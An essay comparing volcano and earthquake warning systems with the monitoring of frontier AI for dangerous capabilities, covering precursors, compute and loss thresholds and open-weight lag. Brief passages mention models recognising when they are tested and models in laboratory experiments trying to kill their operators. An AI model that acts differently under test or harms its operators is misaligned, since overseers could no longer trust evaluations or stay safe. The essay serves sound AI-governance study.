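# Volcano and earthquake warning institutions as a model for detecting dangerous AI capabilities

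## Geological surveys, AI monitoring and the argument for comparing them

Geological surveys are government agencies that study a country's rocks, minerals and water, and often its volcanoes and its faults, the fractures along which blocks of crust slip and cause earthquakes. Some also warn the public of danger, although they cannot predict it. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS) in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*, a prediction must give the date and time, the place and the magnitude, and nobody has ever done that for a major earthquake. The agencies instead publish probabilities over a number of years, ranked alert levels and automatic alarms. These are weaker than predictions, but they are widely used, from setting building rules to braking trains.

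Companies and governments that monitor artificial intelligence face a similar problem. They fear that some AI system will help cause a disaster, but they cannot say which system or when, and they want enough warning to act. Geological agencies have worked under those conditions for decades in public view, so it is reasonable to ask how much of their practice would work for AI.

### Hazard and risk

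Geologists keep apart two words that everyday speech runs together. A hazard, as USGS defines it, is a dangerous process, substance, activity or condition that may kill people, damage property or disrupt society. Risk is the potential for loss when something of value lies in the way and the outcome is uncertain. The agency illustrates this with a rockfall. Rocks tumbling down an empty cliff are a hazard; put a house at the foot of the cliff and there is a risk. Analysts who want a number multiply:

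risk = probability of the hazardous event × loss if it happens

Suppose a $500,000 house stands below a cliff, and rocks big enough to wreck it fall once every fifty years on average. The risk is then about $10,000 a year. Moving the house reduces the risk to nearly zero, even though the cliff is as dangerous as before.

A volcano can endanger more people than those who live near it. Few people live on Pagan, a volcanic island in the western Pacific, but its eruptions can threaten international air traffic, according to USGS's *What We Do*. USGS therefore ranks the 161 potentially active volcanoes in the United States by "threat", which combines the hazards each volcano could produce and the people, property and infrastructure those hazards could reach.

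For AI, the hazard is a system with an ability that could do severe harm. The risk also depends on who can use the system, what safeguards are in place and how well defended the likely targets are. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore create very different levels of risk.

### What the agencies do

USGS runs five volcano observatories, named for Alaska, California, the Cascades, Hawaii and Yellowstone. Each is responsible for a region and issues the formal notices for the volcanoes there. Most rely on partners. USGS runs the Alaska observatory, for example, jointly with the state university and the state geological survey. The network is small. According to USGS, it typically costs around $25 million a year and employs about 120 of the agency's staff.

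Much of the work happens while a volcano is quiet. Geologists map and date the deposits of past eruptions, then use that record to map where lava, ash and mudflows could go. Technicians install seismometers to detect small earthquakes, satellite positioning receivers and tiltmeters to measure swelling ground, and gas sensors. The instruments have to be in place early because staff need to know a volcano's normal activity before they can recognise a change. When activity changes, staff must judge whether it will lead to an eruption or die down, and then tell officials, airlines and residents what they think. They also investigate false reports of eruptions and help local governments plan evacuations well before any crisis.

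Monitoring of US volcanoes is uneven. Mount St. Helens has about 25 monitoring sites on and around it, but USGS's *Comparison of Earthquake Early Warning Systems and the National Volcano Early Warning* (2023) reports that many US volcanoes have too few instruments and that others have obsolete ones.

Japan's weather service, the Japan Meteorological Agency, monitors both volcanoes and earthquakes. Its public brochure *Volcanoes* reports 111 active volcanoes in the country. The agency watches 50 of them around the clock from centres in Tokyo, Sapporo, Sendai and Fukuoka. An expert committee chose those 50 by considering which volcanoes might erupt within the next century or so and how an eruption would affect society. Mobile teams visit the rest on a schedule and go out quickly when something changes. For earthquakes, the agency uses about 300 of its own seismometers and more than 1,500 belonging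 to other organisations, according to its *Earthquakes and Tsunamis*. Its operations centres in Tokyo and Osaka duplicate each other so that warnings continue if a disaster disables one.

### Three products called a warning

Agencies and journalists use "warning" for products that cover periods from ten seconds to thirty years.

A long-term hazard assessment covers decades. USGS estimates a 60% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the Los Angeles region within thirty years, and a 31% chance of one of magnitude 7.5 or more. Seismologists usually get such figures from the average rate of past earthquakes. Where a fault has no recorded history, they can use how fast it slips. In a made-up example, if strain builds up on a fault at 5 millimetres a year and a large earthquake there would release 3 metres of slip, the strain takes 600 years to build up, which gives a chance of about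 1 in 600 in any year. Engineers use such figures to write building codes and planners use them to decide where hospitals should go, but people don't evacuate because of them.

Short-term forecasts and alert levels cover the coming days to months, and sometimes a shorter period. After a large earthquake, aftershocks become less frequent in a fairly regular way, so seismologists can give the probability of another damaging one in the coming week. Worldwide, about 5% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one nearby within a week. Volcanologists more often publish an alert level than a probability. USGS's *Alert Level System* has four levels, from Normal to Warning. Officials use these forecasts and alert levels to decide when to close a summit to climbers or start moving elderly residents out.

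Automatic earthquake alerts go out after the earthquake has started and give seconds of warning. An earthquake sends out a fast, mild wave and a slower, damaging one. Seismometers near the source detect the fast wave, computers estimate how strongly the ground will shake and where, and alerts reach phones before the damaging wave arrives, which leaves time to get under a table. The Japan Meteorological Agency also lists slowing trains and controlling factory lines among the uses.

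USGS published a fact sheet to clear up confusion between two of its systems, both of which have "early warning" in their names. ShakeAlert sends automatic earthquake messages on the West Coast. The National Volcano Early Warning System is a plan to put enough instruments on the most threatening volcanoes for observatories to give notice minutes to months before an eruption. It does not send messages to phones. Early warning of AI harm could likewise mean either automatic alerts or enough monitoring to give advance notice.

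### Frontier AI and capability evaluation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human help, using tools such as a web browser. In late 2026, examples of frontier AI include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed amount of training computation. The frontier therefore moves as models improve, and anyone monitoring it has to keep updating the list of systems to watch.

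A dangerous capability is an ability that could enable severe harm, either through misuse of an AI system or through the system's own actions. The standard example is carrying out a cyberattack. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at Google DeepMind, also listed deceiving people in conversation, manipulating them into harmful acts, and helping to design a biological or chemical weapon.

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, usually run shortly before or after release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes one reported in November 2025 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute. The institute tested fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two of the models high risk. It was concerned, among other things, about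 how often people with no professional training could get complete attack code from a model.

Evaluators also want to know about a model's "alignment", meaning how far it behaves as its makers intend, including whether it is inclined to use its abilities for harm. But *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023) proposes a rule of thumb for deciding how careful to be that doesn't depend on the answer. Developers should treat a system as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it were misused or poorly aligned. Geologists similarly rate a volcano by what it could do.

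### How "early warning" entered AI policy

The phrase "early warning" was in use before DeepMind adopted it. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments continuously measure AI research and deployed systems, and named early warning as one of the uses. For instance, governments could track who was using very large amounts of computing power, as a clue to who will soon have a highly capable system. Shevlane's May 2023 post used the phrase in its title but applied it more narrowly, to tests for dangerous capabilities during training, before release and afterwards, with outside researchers and auditors running some of them.

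Official statements then took up similar language, most explicitly in China. The national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for mass monitoring and prevention. At a Politburo study session that April, President Xi Jinping called for systems for technical monitoring, "early risk warning" and emergency response for AI. In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines that follow the four phases of the country's emergency law, including "monitoring and early warning", and recommend automatic real-time monitoring of AI services' inputs and outputs. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-based Concordia AI had meanwhile proposed "yellow lines" as early warning indicators, with "red lines" beyond them for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues describe all of these.

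Geologists distinguish between long-term hazard assessments, alert levels and automatic alerts, and AI warning methods can be sorted the same way. A capability evaluation is nearest to a long-term hazard assessment, because it shows what a system could do but gives little indication of whether anyone will do it this month. Yellow lines work more like alert levels. Real-time monitoring of a service is more like an automatic alert, since an attack has usually begun by the time it is detected. A government that funded only one of these could claim, with some justification, to have an early warning system for AI, but it would lack the other two.

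Most writers on AI who look for a model in another field choose nuclear safety, epidemics or the failures of intelligence services, and few choose geology. Whittlestone and Clark compared their proposal with inflation statistics, traffic counts and the medical data that governments used during COVID-19. Zhang and colleagues drew on fire safety, writing that they wanted the equivalent of fire-resistant building codes more than of fire escapes. Even the Chinese plan only lists AI alongside earthquakes and does not borrow methods from seismology.

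### The argument in six premises

The argument for modeling AI monitoring on geological surveys has six premises. Writers on AI have defended some of them separately and for other purposes. "Serious harm" here means at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage, the scale that Zhang and colleagues call a catastrophe.

1. Observable signals precede serious harm. At a volcano these are swelling ground, swarms of small earthquakes and changes in gas. For AI they would be test results, research findings or minor incidents that turn up before the disaster does. Whittlestone and Clark held a version of this view: the technologies that matter most in future will grow out of research that anyone can already measure.

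2. People can turn the signals into agreed thresholds. Observatory staff need to know before a crisis which readings justify a higher alert level. The World Internet Conference asks for the same in AI, with capability thresholds set in advance wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

3. Someone can estimate the chance of harm, and others can check the estimates. If seismologists give a 5% chance of a larger successor to each of a thousand earthquakes, about fifty should have one. An AI monitor would likewise need to state probabilities and then collect enough outcomes to score them.

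4. People who hear the chance respond sensibly. They neither ignore a small probability nor treat it as a certainty, and they keep listening after a warning that came to nothing. Shevlane counts on something of the kind in asking developers to report their results so that others can prepare.

5. A body with access and independence does the watching. For a volcano, access mostly means permission and a helicopter. For AI it means getting inside companies, and proposals differ on how far. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to own the core of the monitoring system but to see no more of a company's products than an ordinary customer sees. Shevlane would have developers run the tests themselves and open their models to outside auditors as well.

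6. The hazard does not change because someone watches it. A seismometer has no effect on the magma underneath. The matching claim for AI is that models behave under test as they do in use, and that developers and attackers carry on as before when they know a monitor is there.

If all six premises hold, an agency modelled on a volcano observatory could give useful notice of serious harm from frontier AI. If one fails, the effect depends on the type of warning. A thirty-year probability requires a record of past events, or some substitute for it, but no precursor, so it depends on premise 3 and hardly at all on premise 1. An alert level that rises with unrest needs premises 1 and 2. An automatic alert needs no forecast, but the harm must start somewhere detectable and take longer to arrive than the message. Seismologists cannot predict earthquakes, but they still issue long-term probabilities,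 aftershock forecasts and automatic alerts.

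## Precursors: signals that come before a harmful event

A precursor is an observable change that tends to come before a harmful event. Many volcanoes produce them, but no one has found one that can be used to predict a particular earthquake, even though seismologists and volcanologists study the same crust with many of the same instruments. The first premise of the argument for an AI observatory is that observable signals precede serious harm, so it helps to know why volcanoes and faults differ.

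### How rising magma produces signals

Magma (molten rock) collects in reservoirs several kilometres underground. When more arrives from below, the pressure rises and the reservoir pushes outward on the rock around it. At first the rock stretches elastically, and the surface above bulges too slightly to see. Tiltmeters measure the change in slope, satellite positioning receivers measure how far a point on the ground has moved, and radar satellites map the swelling across a whole mountain.

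Rock can stretch only so far before it cracks. Blocks then slip along small faults and cause swarms of small earthquakes, which seismometers record. The waves reach the nearest instruments first, so staff can work out where each earthquake began. If the earthquakes get shallower over several days, magma may be rising. A volcano that has been quiet for centuries usually has no open channel, so the magma has to crack rock to make a new one.

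Deep magma holds dissolved water vapour, carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide, much as an unopened bottle of soda holds its fizz. As the magma rises towards the surface, the pressure on it drops, and the gases form bubbles and leak out through cracks. A jump in sulphur dioxide at the summit suggests that magma has reached a shallow depth. Scientific American also lists sound too low for humans to hear among the signs that observatories use.

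Volcanologists call a worrying combination of such changes "unrest". Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann (2013), in *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century*, define it as a departure from a volcano's background behaviour that causes concern because an eruption might follow. They count five kinds of indicator: earthquakes, ground deformation, gas, heat, and changes in a crater lake, such as its temperature or colour. Rising magma can cause all five, and different instruments measure them, so seeing several at once is much better evidence than seeing only a gas plume.

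### Pinatubo, 1991

Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had been quiet for more than 500 years when it began to shake and vent steam in April 1991. About 250,000 people lived nearby, in several cities and on a large US Air Force base. Scientists from the Philippines and the United States quickly installed instruments on the mountain, but without earlier measurements they could not tell what was normal there.

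They could, however, study the deposits of past eruptions. According to Quanta Magazine's *Will We Ever Be Able To Forecast Volcanic Eruptions Like Weather?* (2026), that quick survey became the basis for the forecast. Mike Poland, who runs the Yellowstone observatory, summarized its conclusion as, "when this thing erupts, it only erupts big". By early June ash and lava were coming out of the volcano's sides, and officials ordered an evacuation. The eruption began a few days later, on June 12, and peaked on June 15, when it destroyed the summit and left a hole 2.5 kilometres wide. More than 800 people died, most of them when roofs collapsed under rain-soaked ash. Many more would have died without the evacuation.

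Quanta Magazine nevertheless calls the forecast an educated guess. The deposits showed how big an eruption was likely to be, and the instruments showed that activity was increasing, but nobody could have predicted the date, June 12, or how the eruption would unfold. If the magma had stalled in early June, the scientists would have had the same evidence, and people would have remembered the forecast as an expensive false alarm.

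Forecasts are much more precise at volcanoes that erupt often. Staff at Stromboli and Etna in Italy can give a few hours' notice of an outburst. At Kīlauea in Hawaii and on Iceland's Reykjanes Peninsula, scientists can track magma underground and predict where lava will emerge, and when, to within an hour or so. Scientists have watched many eruptions at these volcanoes, which rarely explode on a large scale. They have had far less practice with the dangerous volcanoes that produce large explosions.

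### How often unrest ends in an eruption

Volcanic unrest often doesn't end in an eruption, and Pinatubo is a famous success partly because its unrest did. An analysis of more than 4,000 reports collected by the Smithsonian Institution's Global Volcanism Program confirmed earlier findings that over half of unrest episodes do not lead directly to an eruption. The analysis covered the 427 volcanoes that had unrest or erupted between 2000 and 2022. Jessica Johnson, a geophysicist at the University of East Anglia, told Quanta Magazine that even unrest that looks as if it will end in an eruption fails to do so 50% of the time.

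A warning that is right only half the time is much more useful than no warning. Suppose a volcano erupts once a century on average, so the chance of an eruption in an ordinary month is about 1 in 1,200. If unrest begins and the chance of an eruption over the next five months rises to 50%, that is about 10% a month. This is more than a hundred times the usual figure, and enough to justify closing the summit.

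That base rate counts only unrest that led directly to an eruption. Rabaul, a volcano in Papua New Guinea, had alarming unrest from 1983 to 1985 but did not erupt until about ten years later. An observatory that had to score its warning within a year would have recorded a false alarm. The analysis of 427 volcanoes also found that more than half of recent large eruptions came after separate episodes of unrest or minor eruptions in earlier years. Some episodes that don't lead directly to an eruption may therefore be part of a longer build-up.

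Warning time also varies by type of volcano. Phillipson and colleagues examined reports on 228 volcanoes from January 2000 to July 2011 and calculated the median length of unrest before an eruption. It was about a month for stratovolcanoes (steep cones), about two months for large calderas (basins left by collapse), almost five months for shield volcanoes (broad and gently sloping), and only two days for complex volcanoes (several vents or overlapping cones). The length of the quiet period before the unrest poorly predicted how long the unrest would last.

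All these figures depend on how closely each volcano was monitored. The database had information on earthquakes for 121 of the 228 volcanoes, and on ground deformation for only 27. Many of the others may have swollen without anyone measuring or reporting it. Observers also judge for themselves what counts as unrest, since normal activity at one volcano would be alarming at another. An eruption at a poorly monitored volcano can seem to come without warning, while a well-monitored volcano will accumulate records of unrest that didn't lead to an eruption. The same bias would affect any count of AI warning signs, because the companies that look hardest would probably report the most.

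### Steam-driven eruptions

Even a well-monitored volcano can erupt without noticeable warning. Pressure can keep water trapped near hot magma liquid far above its normal boiling point. If the rock seal above the water cracks, the pressure drops and the water flashes into steam, which expands and blows out the rock. This can happen without new magma rising through the crust, so the earthquakes and ground swelling that accompany rising magma may be absent or too slight to notice.

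Steam explosions often happen without discernible warning signs, even on heavily monitored volcanoes, and they can release the magma underneath. One killed dozens of hikers on Japan's Mount Ontake in 2014. They can also cause false alarms about larger eruptions. On the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe in 1976, abnormal activity led officials to evacuate more than 70,000 people, and the volcano produced a series of steam explosions before it quietened down. Nobody died from the activity, and the large magmatic eruption that officials feared never came.

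An observatory can therefore monitor the right volcano and still miss how it becomes dangerous. Similarly, a company that thoroughly tests whether its models can help with biological weapons could be surprised by something else those models do.

### Extrapolating to a failure time

Sometimes the signals accelerate in a way that suggests a date. The volcanologist Barry Voight set out a method for using this in 1988, now usually called the failure forecast method. As rock weakens, each new crack makes further cracking easier, so the rate of small earthquakes rises faster and faster. In the simplest version the acceleration is proportional to the square of the rate:

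dR/dt = A × R²

Here R is the number of earthquakes per day and A is a constant that volcanologists estimate from the data. Solving the equation gives

1/R = A × (T − t)

where t is the current time and T is the failure time. A graph of R curves upward towards infinity, which is hard to extend by eye. A graph of 1/R is a straight line sloping down, and the line reaches zero at T. Here is an invented example:

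| Day | Earthquakes per day (R) | 1/R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 25 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 50 | 0.02 |

The last column falls by 0.01 a day, so it will reach zero on day 10. The method needs no record of earlier normal activity, so it suits volcanoes like Pinatubo, where instruments are installed late. The shape of the acceleration also transfers between volcanoes better than a fixed threshold for earthquakes per day, because the daily count depends on the local rock and on how sensitive the instruments are.

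Real data are much less tidy than the table. With an expected count of 25 on day 6, chance alone could easily give 20 or 30. A line from day 0 through a count of 20 reaches zero on day 12, and a line through 30 reaches it on day 9. So on day 6 the remaining time could be anywhere from three to six days, even with perfect instruments and a volcano that follows the equation. The simple version also assumes that stress builds at a steady rate, and the acceleration usually becomes clear only in the last several days.

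The method estimates when the rock will break, but an eruption may not follow. Magma may reach the surface almost at once, take several weeks, stall in the new crack, or never enter it. Diana Roman, a volcanologist at Carnegie Science, told Quanta Magazine that volcanologists do not fully understand what makes a stable magma reservoir fail.

### The search for earthquake precursors

Seismologists have looked for similar signals on faults, with much less success. After an earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, Italy's civil protection department appointed an international commission to review what was known. According to its report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), most proposed prediction methods rely on a "diagnostic precursor", a signal that indicates with high probability where, when and how large a coming earthquake will be.

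Researchers had tested many possible earthquake precursors. They measured strain in the ground, the speed of seismic waves through rock, and how well the rock conducted electricity. They tracked water levels in wells and radon, a radioactive gas, in groundwater, soil and air. Others looked for electromagnetic disturbances, patches of unusual heat, strange animal behaviour and patterns in smaller earthquakes. Jordan and colleagues concluded that the search had not produced a successful short-term prediction scheme.

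A candidate precursor can look promising and still be useless. Suppose the radon level in a well jumps ten times a year, in a region that has one large earthquake every fifty years, so there are 500 jumps for every earthquake. Even if a jump came before every earthquake, only 1 jump in 500 would be followed by one. The signal could still look promising to someone who checks the well's records only after an earthquake, because they would find the jump that came before it and miss the other 499.

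Researchers have not settled why earthquakes are so much harder to predict than volcanic eruptions. One plausible reason is that magma has to travel through kilometres of rock before it erupts, while a fault can stay under stress for centuries and then slip without anything new having to arrive. Jordan and colleagues say only that earthquake predictability is poorly understood. Aftershock forecasts work and are useful, but they usually put the chance of a large earthquake below 1% a day, so they fall well short of a diagnostic precursor.

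### Training compute as an AI precursor

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the nearest AI equivalent to ground swelling. Performing these operations requires chips, buildings and electricity, which are hard to hide, and it has to happen before the finished model exists. Lawmakers and researchers have often used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold above which a model deserves special attention.

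In December 2026 Anthropic gave strong reasons to doubt the threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, announced that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that set new performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms and considered compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a rule based on 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and said that since June Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers.

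Lowering a compute threshold helps only for a while. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model with that ability that took 10²⁶ operations to train this year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Models with the same ability would eventually fall below any fixed threshold. An AI monitor therefore cannot safely reuse a compute threshold from one year to the next, or from one company to another if one trains more efficiently, just as volcanologists cannot apply an earthquake count from one volcano to another.

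Compute is still somewhat useful as a signal. A training run much larger than any before it is a good reason to examine the model closely, but a small run is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Measures closer to what a model can do

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), prefers to measure how well a model predicts text. Developers train a model on a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then measure how badly it predicts text it has not seen. They call the result loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Loss is attractive because it tends to fall smoothly as developers scale up training, while particular skills are much harder to predict.

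Recent figures on pretraining loss look a little like accelerating volcanic activity. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data on 13 models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

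Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reached about 0.68 to 0.7, but added, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). So the measure might signal that new capabilities are coming without showing which ones to prepare for. Davidmanheim also notes that companies divide text into pieces of different sizes, so their per-piece scores are not directly comparable.

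Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers train a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than OpenAI's o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. The tests were not run under identical conditions, but that is unlikely to account for gaps of this kind. Companies could also manipulate the number. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

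Monitors could instead use evaluations to directly measure the abilities they fear, but these tests become less useful over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years of release, and that test questions leak into training data. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four. Some models also recognise when they may be under test.

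Even a good measure of capability has to be interpreted. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted straight lines, hyperbolas and other curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's progress sped up later, which set off an argument about whether AI was now accelerating AI research. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more ordinary explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If both companies got the same one-off boost at different times, Anthropic's acceleration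 is not a sign of a runaway process.

Volcanologists are familiar with this kind of dispute. When the ground rose under the Italian town of Pozzuoli in the early 1980s, scientists accepted the measurements but disagreed about the cause. Officials moved 40,000 people without ever naming an eruption as the imminent threat.

Predicting a failure date from an AI trend would also be a mistake. Voight's equation gives a date because rock has a limited strength, and nobody has found a comparable limit for AI, such as a score or a loss at which harm begins. Steady doubling quickly produces large numbers, but it never reaches infinity on any date. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, considers a scenario it treats as unlikely, in which the length of task that AI can complete doubles every month. Starting from 87 hours, seven doublings give 11,136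 hours, more than five years of full-time human work. Small changes in the assumed doubling time would change that result by years of work.

### AI's share of AI research, and near misses

Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of a sudden jump is how much AI is speeding up AI research. The reasoning is close to Voight's, in that progress can feed on itself if better models help build better models. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed publishing how large this speedup is, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic released a snapshot of its own figures and planned to have outside evaluators monitor them.

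Outsiders have trouble checking such numbers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together. Volcano observatories also have trouble interpreting their data, but they can publish their seismograms and ask colleagues abroad for their views.

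Near misses are the most intuitive precursor. During tests in 2026, for example, AI agents broke into real companies' systems. The Smithsonian reports show that minor eruptions, and unrest that ends without an eruption, sometimes come before a large eruption, so it is sensible to take small AI incidents seriously. But besides the incidents themselves, a monitor would need to know how many models ran, for how long, and how often a similar incident was followed by nothing worse. Otherwise it would make the same mistake as someone who checks radon levels only after an earthquake. A rise in reported incidents could also mean that companies had become more honest or were running more agents.

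Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals, as observatories do. But agreement among signals is informative only when they can fail independently. Loss, benchmark scores and research speed at one company all depend partly on the same training methods, and the company supplies much of the data.

### The open-weight lag as lead time

One AI signal already gives usable, though limited, notice. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed models, which people can use only through the company that owns them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that make a trained model work, so that anyone can download and run it. Users can then remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot take the model back.

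*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, compared open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity in October 2026. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The gap is shorter on general benchmarks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on December 3, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

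Suppose we learn in January that a closed model can break into a common kind of server. If open models keep lagging closed ones by six or seven months, an open model will have the same skill by July or August, and anyone will be able to use it. Software companies have until then to find and fix the flaws, and they can use the closed model to help. The closed model's skill is a precursor with a mechanism behind it, since other developers need time to reproduce or copy an advance.

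Defenders can start preparing only once somebody notices the skill, so if testers miss it for two months, defenders have four or five months left. If someone steals the closed model's weights, defenders could have no time to prepare for at least one attacker. The gap could also narrow, and measuring it between released models reveals little about the models companies have not released.

There is no such lead time for the first dangerous system, the January model, because the lag measures how long everyone else takes to catch up with it. If the model's developer misuses it or loses control of it, the harm could begin on the day the ability appears. To warn of that harm, monitors would need an earlier signal from inside the company, and the measures above are not yet good enough to provide one reliably.

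In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in October 2026 that AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise, pointing to a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws (Lambert, 2026). This was about six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which fits the lag. The wave doesn't establish much on its own, because defenders also disclose flaws, and they were using stronger closed models at the time.

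### Whether anyone could read the signs

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2024) think experts can identify useful early signs in advance. They call these signs "canaries", after the birds miners carried to detect gas. They propose asking specialists which advances would make others possible, and having them draw the answers as a shared diagram of causes. An advance with many arrows leading out of it deserves close attention. If experts thought, for example, that reliable long-term memory would help AI agents run cyberattacks, manage money and do research, monitors should watch for better memory even though it is harmless by itself.

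Volcanologists also ask experts for structured judgements, especially when a volcano has no recent history. They can then compare those judgements with what volcanoes did. AI specialists have had few chances to make that comparison for severe harm, and Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training often draw very different conclusions about risk from the same data. A diagram of expert opinion is probably a good way to decide what to measure, but it is much weaker evidence that the measurement will work.

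Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, don't think measurement will be enough. Their *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?* compares AI companies with OceanGate, which took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic in a carbon-fibre submersible. OceanGate fitted the hull with acoustic sensors and strain gauges and cited them in answer to critics. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the gauges then showed a permanent change in the hull. Nobody at the company treated it as an emergency. After several more dives, the submersible imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

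Yudkowsky and Soares argue that OceanGate had the data but lacked a mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls with which to tell which readings were dangerous. AI researchers are worse off because they cannot predict how a model's drives will change as it becomes more capable. In laboratory experiments, some models have tried to kill their operators, and researchers cannot tell how far the models were acting out a familiar story about AI. An optimist can always find a reason to dismiss such a sign. Engineers in other fields learned to interpret warning signs by trial and error, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would not survive its first serious error with superintelligence.

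Volcanologists had no complete theory of magma reservoirs when they warned of Pinatubo's eruption in 1991, and they still don't, but their warning saved a great many people. They knew from the deposits that the worst case was very bad, they could see activity increasing, and they had a response that would work even if they were wrong about the details. Missing theory was also only part of the problem at OceanGate. Its director of marine operations warned in 2018 that monitoring was not enough and refused to authorise crewed tests until someone scanned the hull for flaws, and the company fired him. A crude rule to stop diving after any permanent change in the hull would have saved the passengers.

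But volcanologists could use crude methods because other volcanoes had already erupted, and because moving people away from a mountain protects them whatever the magma does next. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is strongest for an AI system that has no predecessors and that people could not get away from. It is much weaker for cyberattacks or fraud, where small harms are frequent and people can learn from them.

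### A volcano or a fault

Whether AI is more like a volcano or a fault will depend on the kind of harm. Widespread misuse of open models looks more like a volcano, because it comes only after a known process that takes months and that people can measure. Harm from the first system with a new ability looks closer to a fault, or to a steam explosion that comes with little warning on a volcano where every instrument is working. A company may know that its models are becoming more capable in general but have no specific sign of what the next one will do.

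New evidence could change this assessment. If dangerous abilities develop gradually over many versions of a model, frequent testing should catch them early, and even the first system to have them would show a visible build-up. If they appear suddenly after a change in training, or when a user connects an old model to new tools, earlier tests will not help much. It also matters whether small incidents and disasters have the same causes. A model that often ignores minor restrictions may be more likely to ignore an important one later, but researchers have not shown this. The signs also have to appear early enough for people to respond. Two days of unrest is enough time to close a hiking trail, but replacing the software in a country's hospitals would take much longer.

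Volcanologists got their base rates by listing thousands of reports of volcanic unrest and checking which episodes ended in eruptions. People who monitor AI could do the same, provided they write down their signals before they know the outcomes and record every time a signal appears and no harm follows. Cyberattacks are the sensible place to start because they are frequent enough to count.

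## Alert levels and the thresholds that trigger them

Premise 2 of the argument for an AI observatory is that people can turn signals into agreed thresholds. For a volcano, a threshold is a reading or finding that changes its alert level. Volcanologists have set thresholds even for volcanoes that nobody has watched erupt, but many of their thresholds have failed.

### Four levels for the ground and four colours for the air

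USGS uses the same four alert levels for every volcano in the United States, and a separate set of colours for aviation.

| Ground level | Meaning | Aviation colour | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Background activity, no eruption | Green | Same as Normal |
| Advisory | Unrest above the known background | Yellow | Same as Advisory |
| Watch | Escalating unrest with a greater chance of eruption, or an eruption with limited hazards | Orange | Escalating unrest with a greater chance of eruption, or an eruption with little or no ash |
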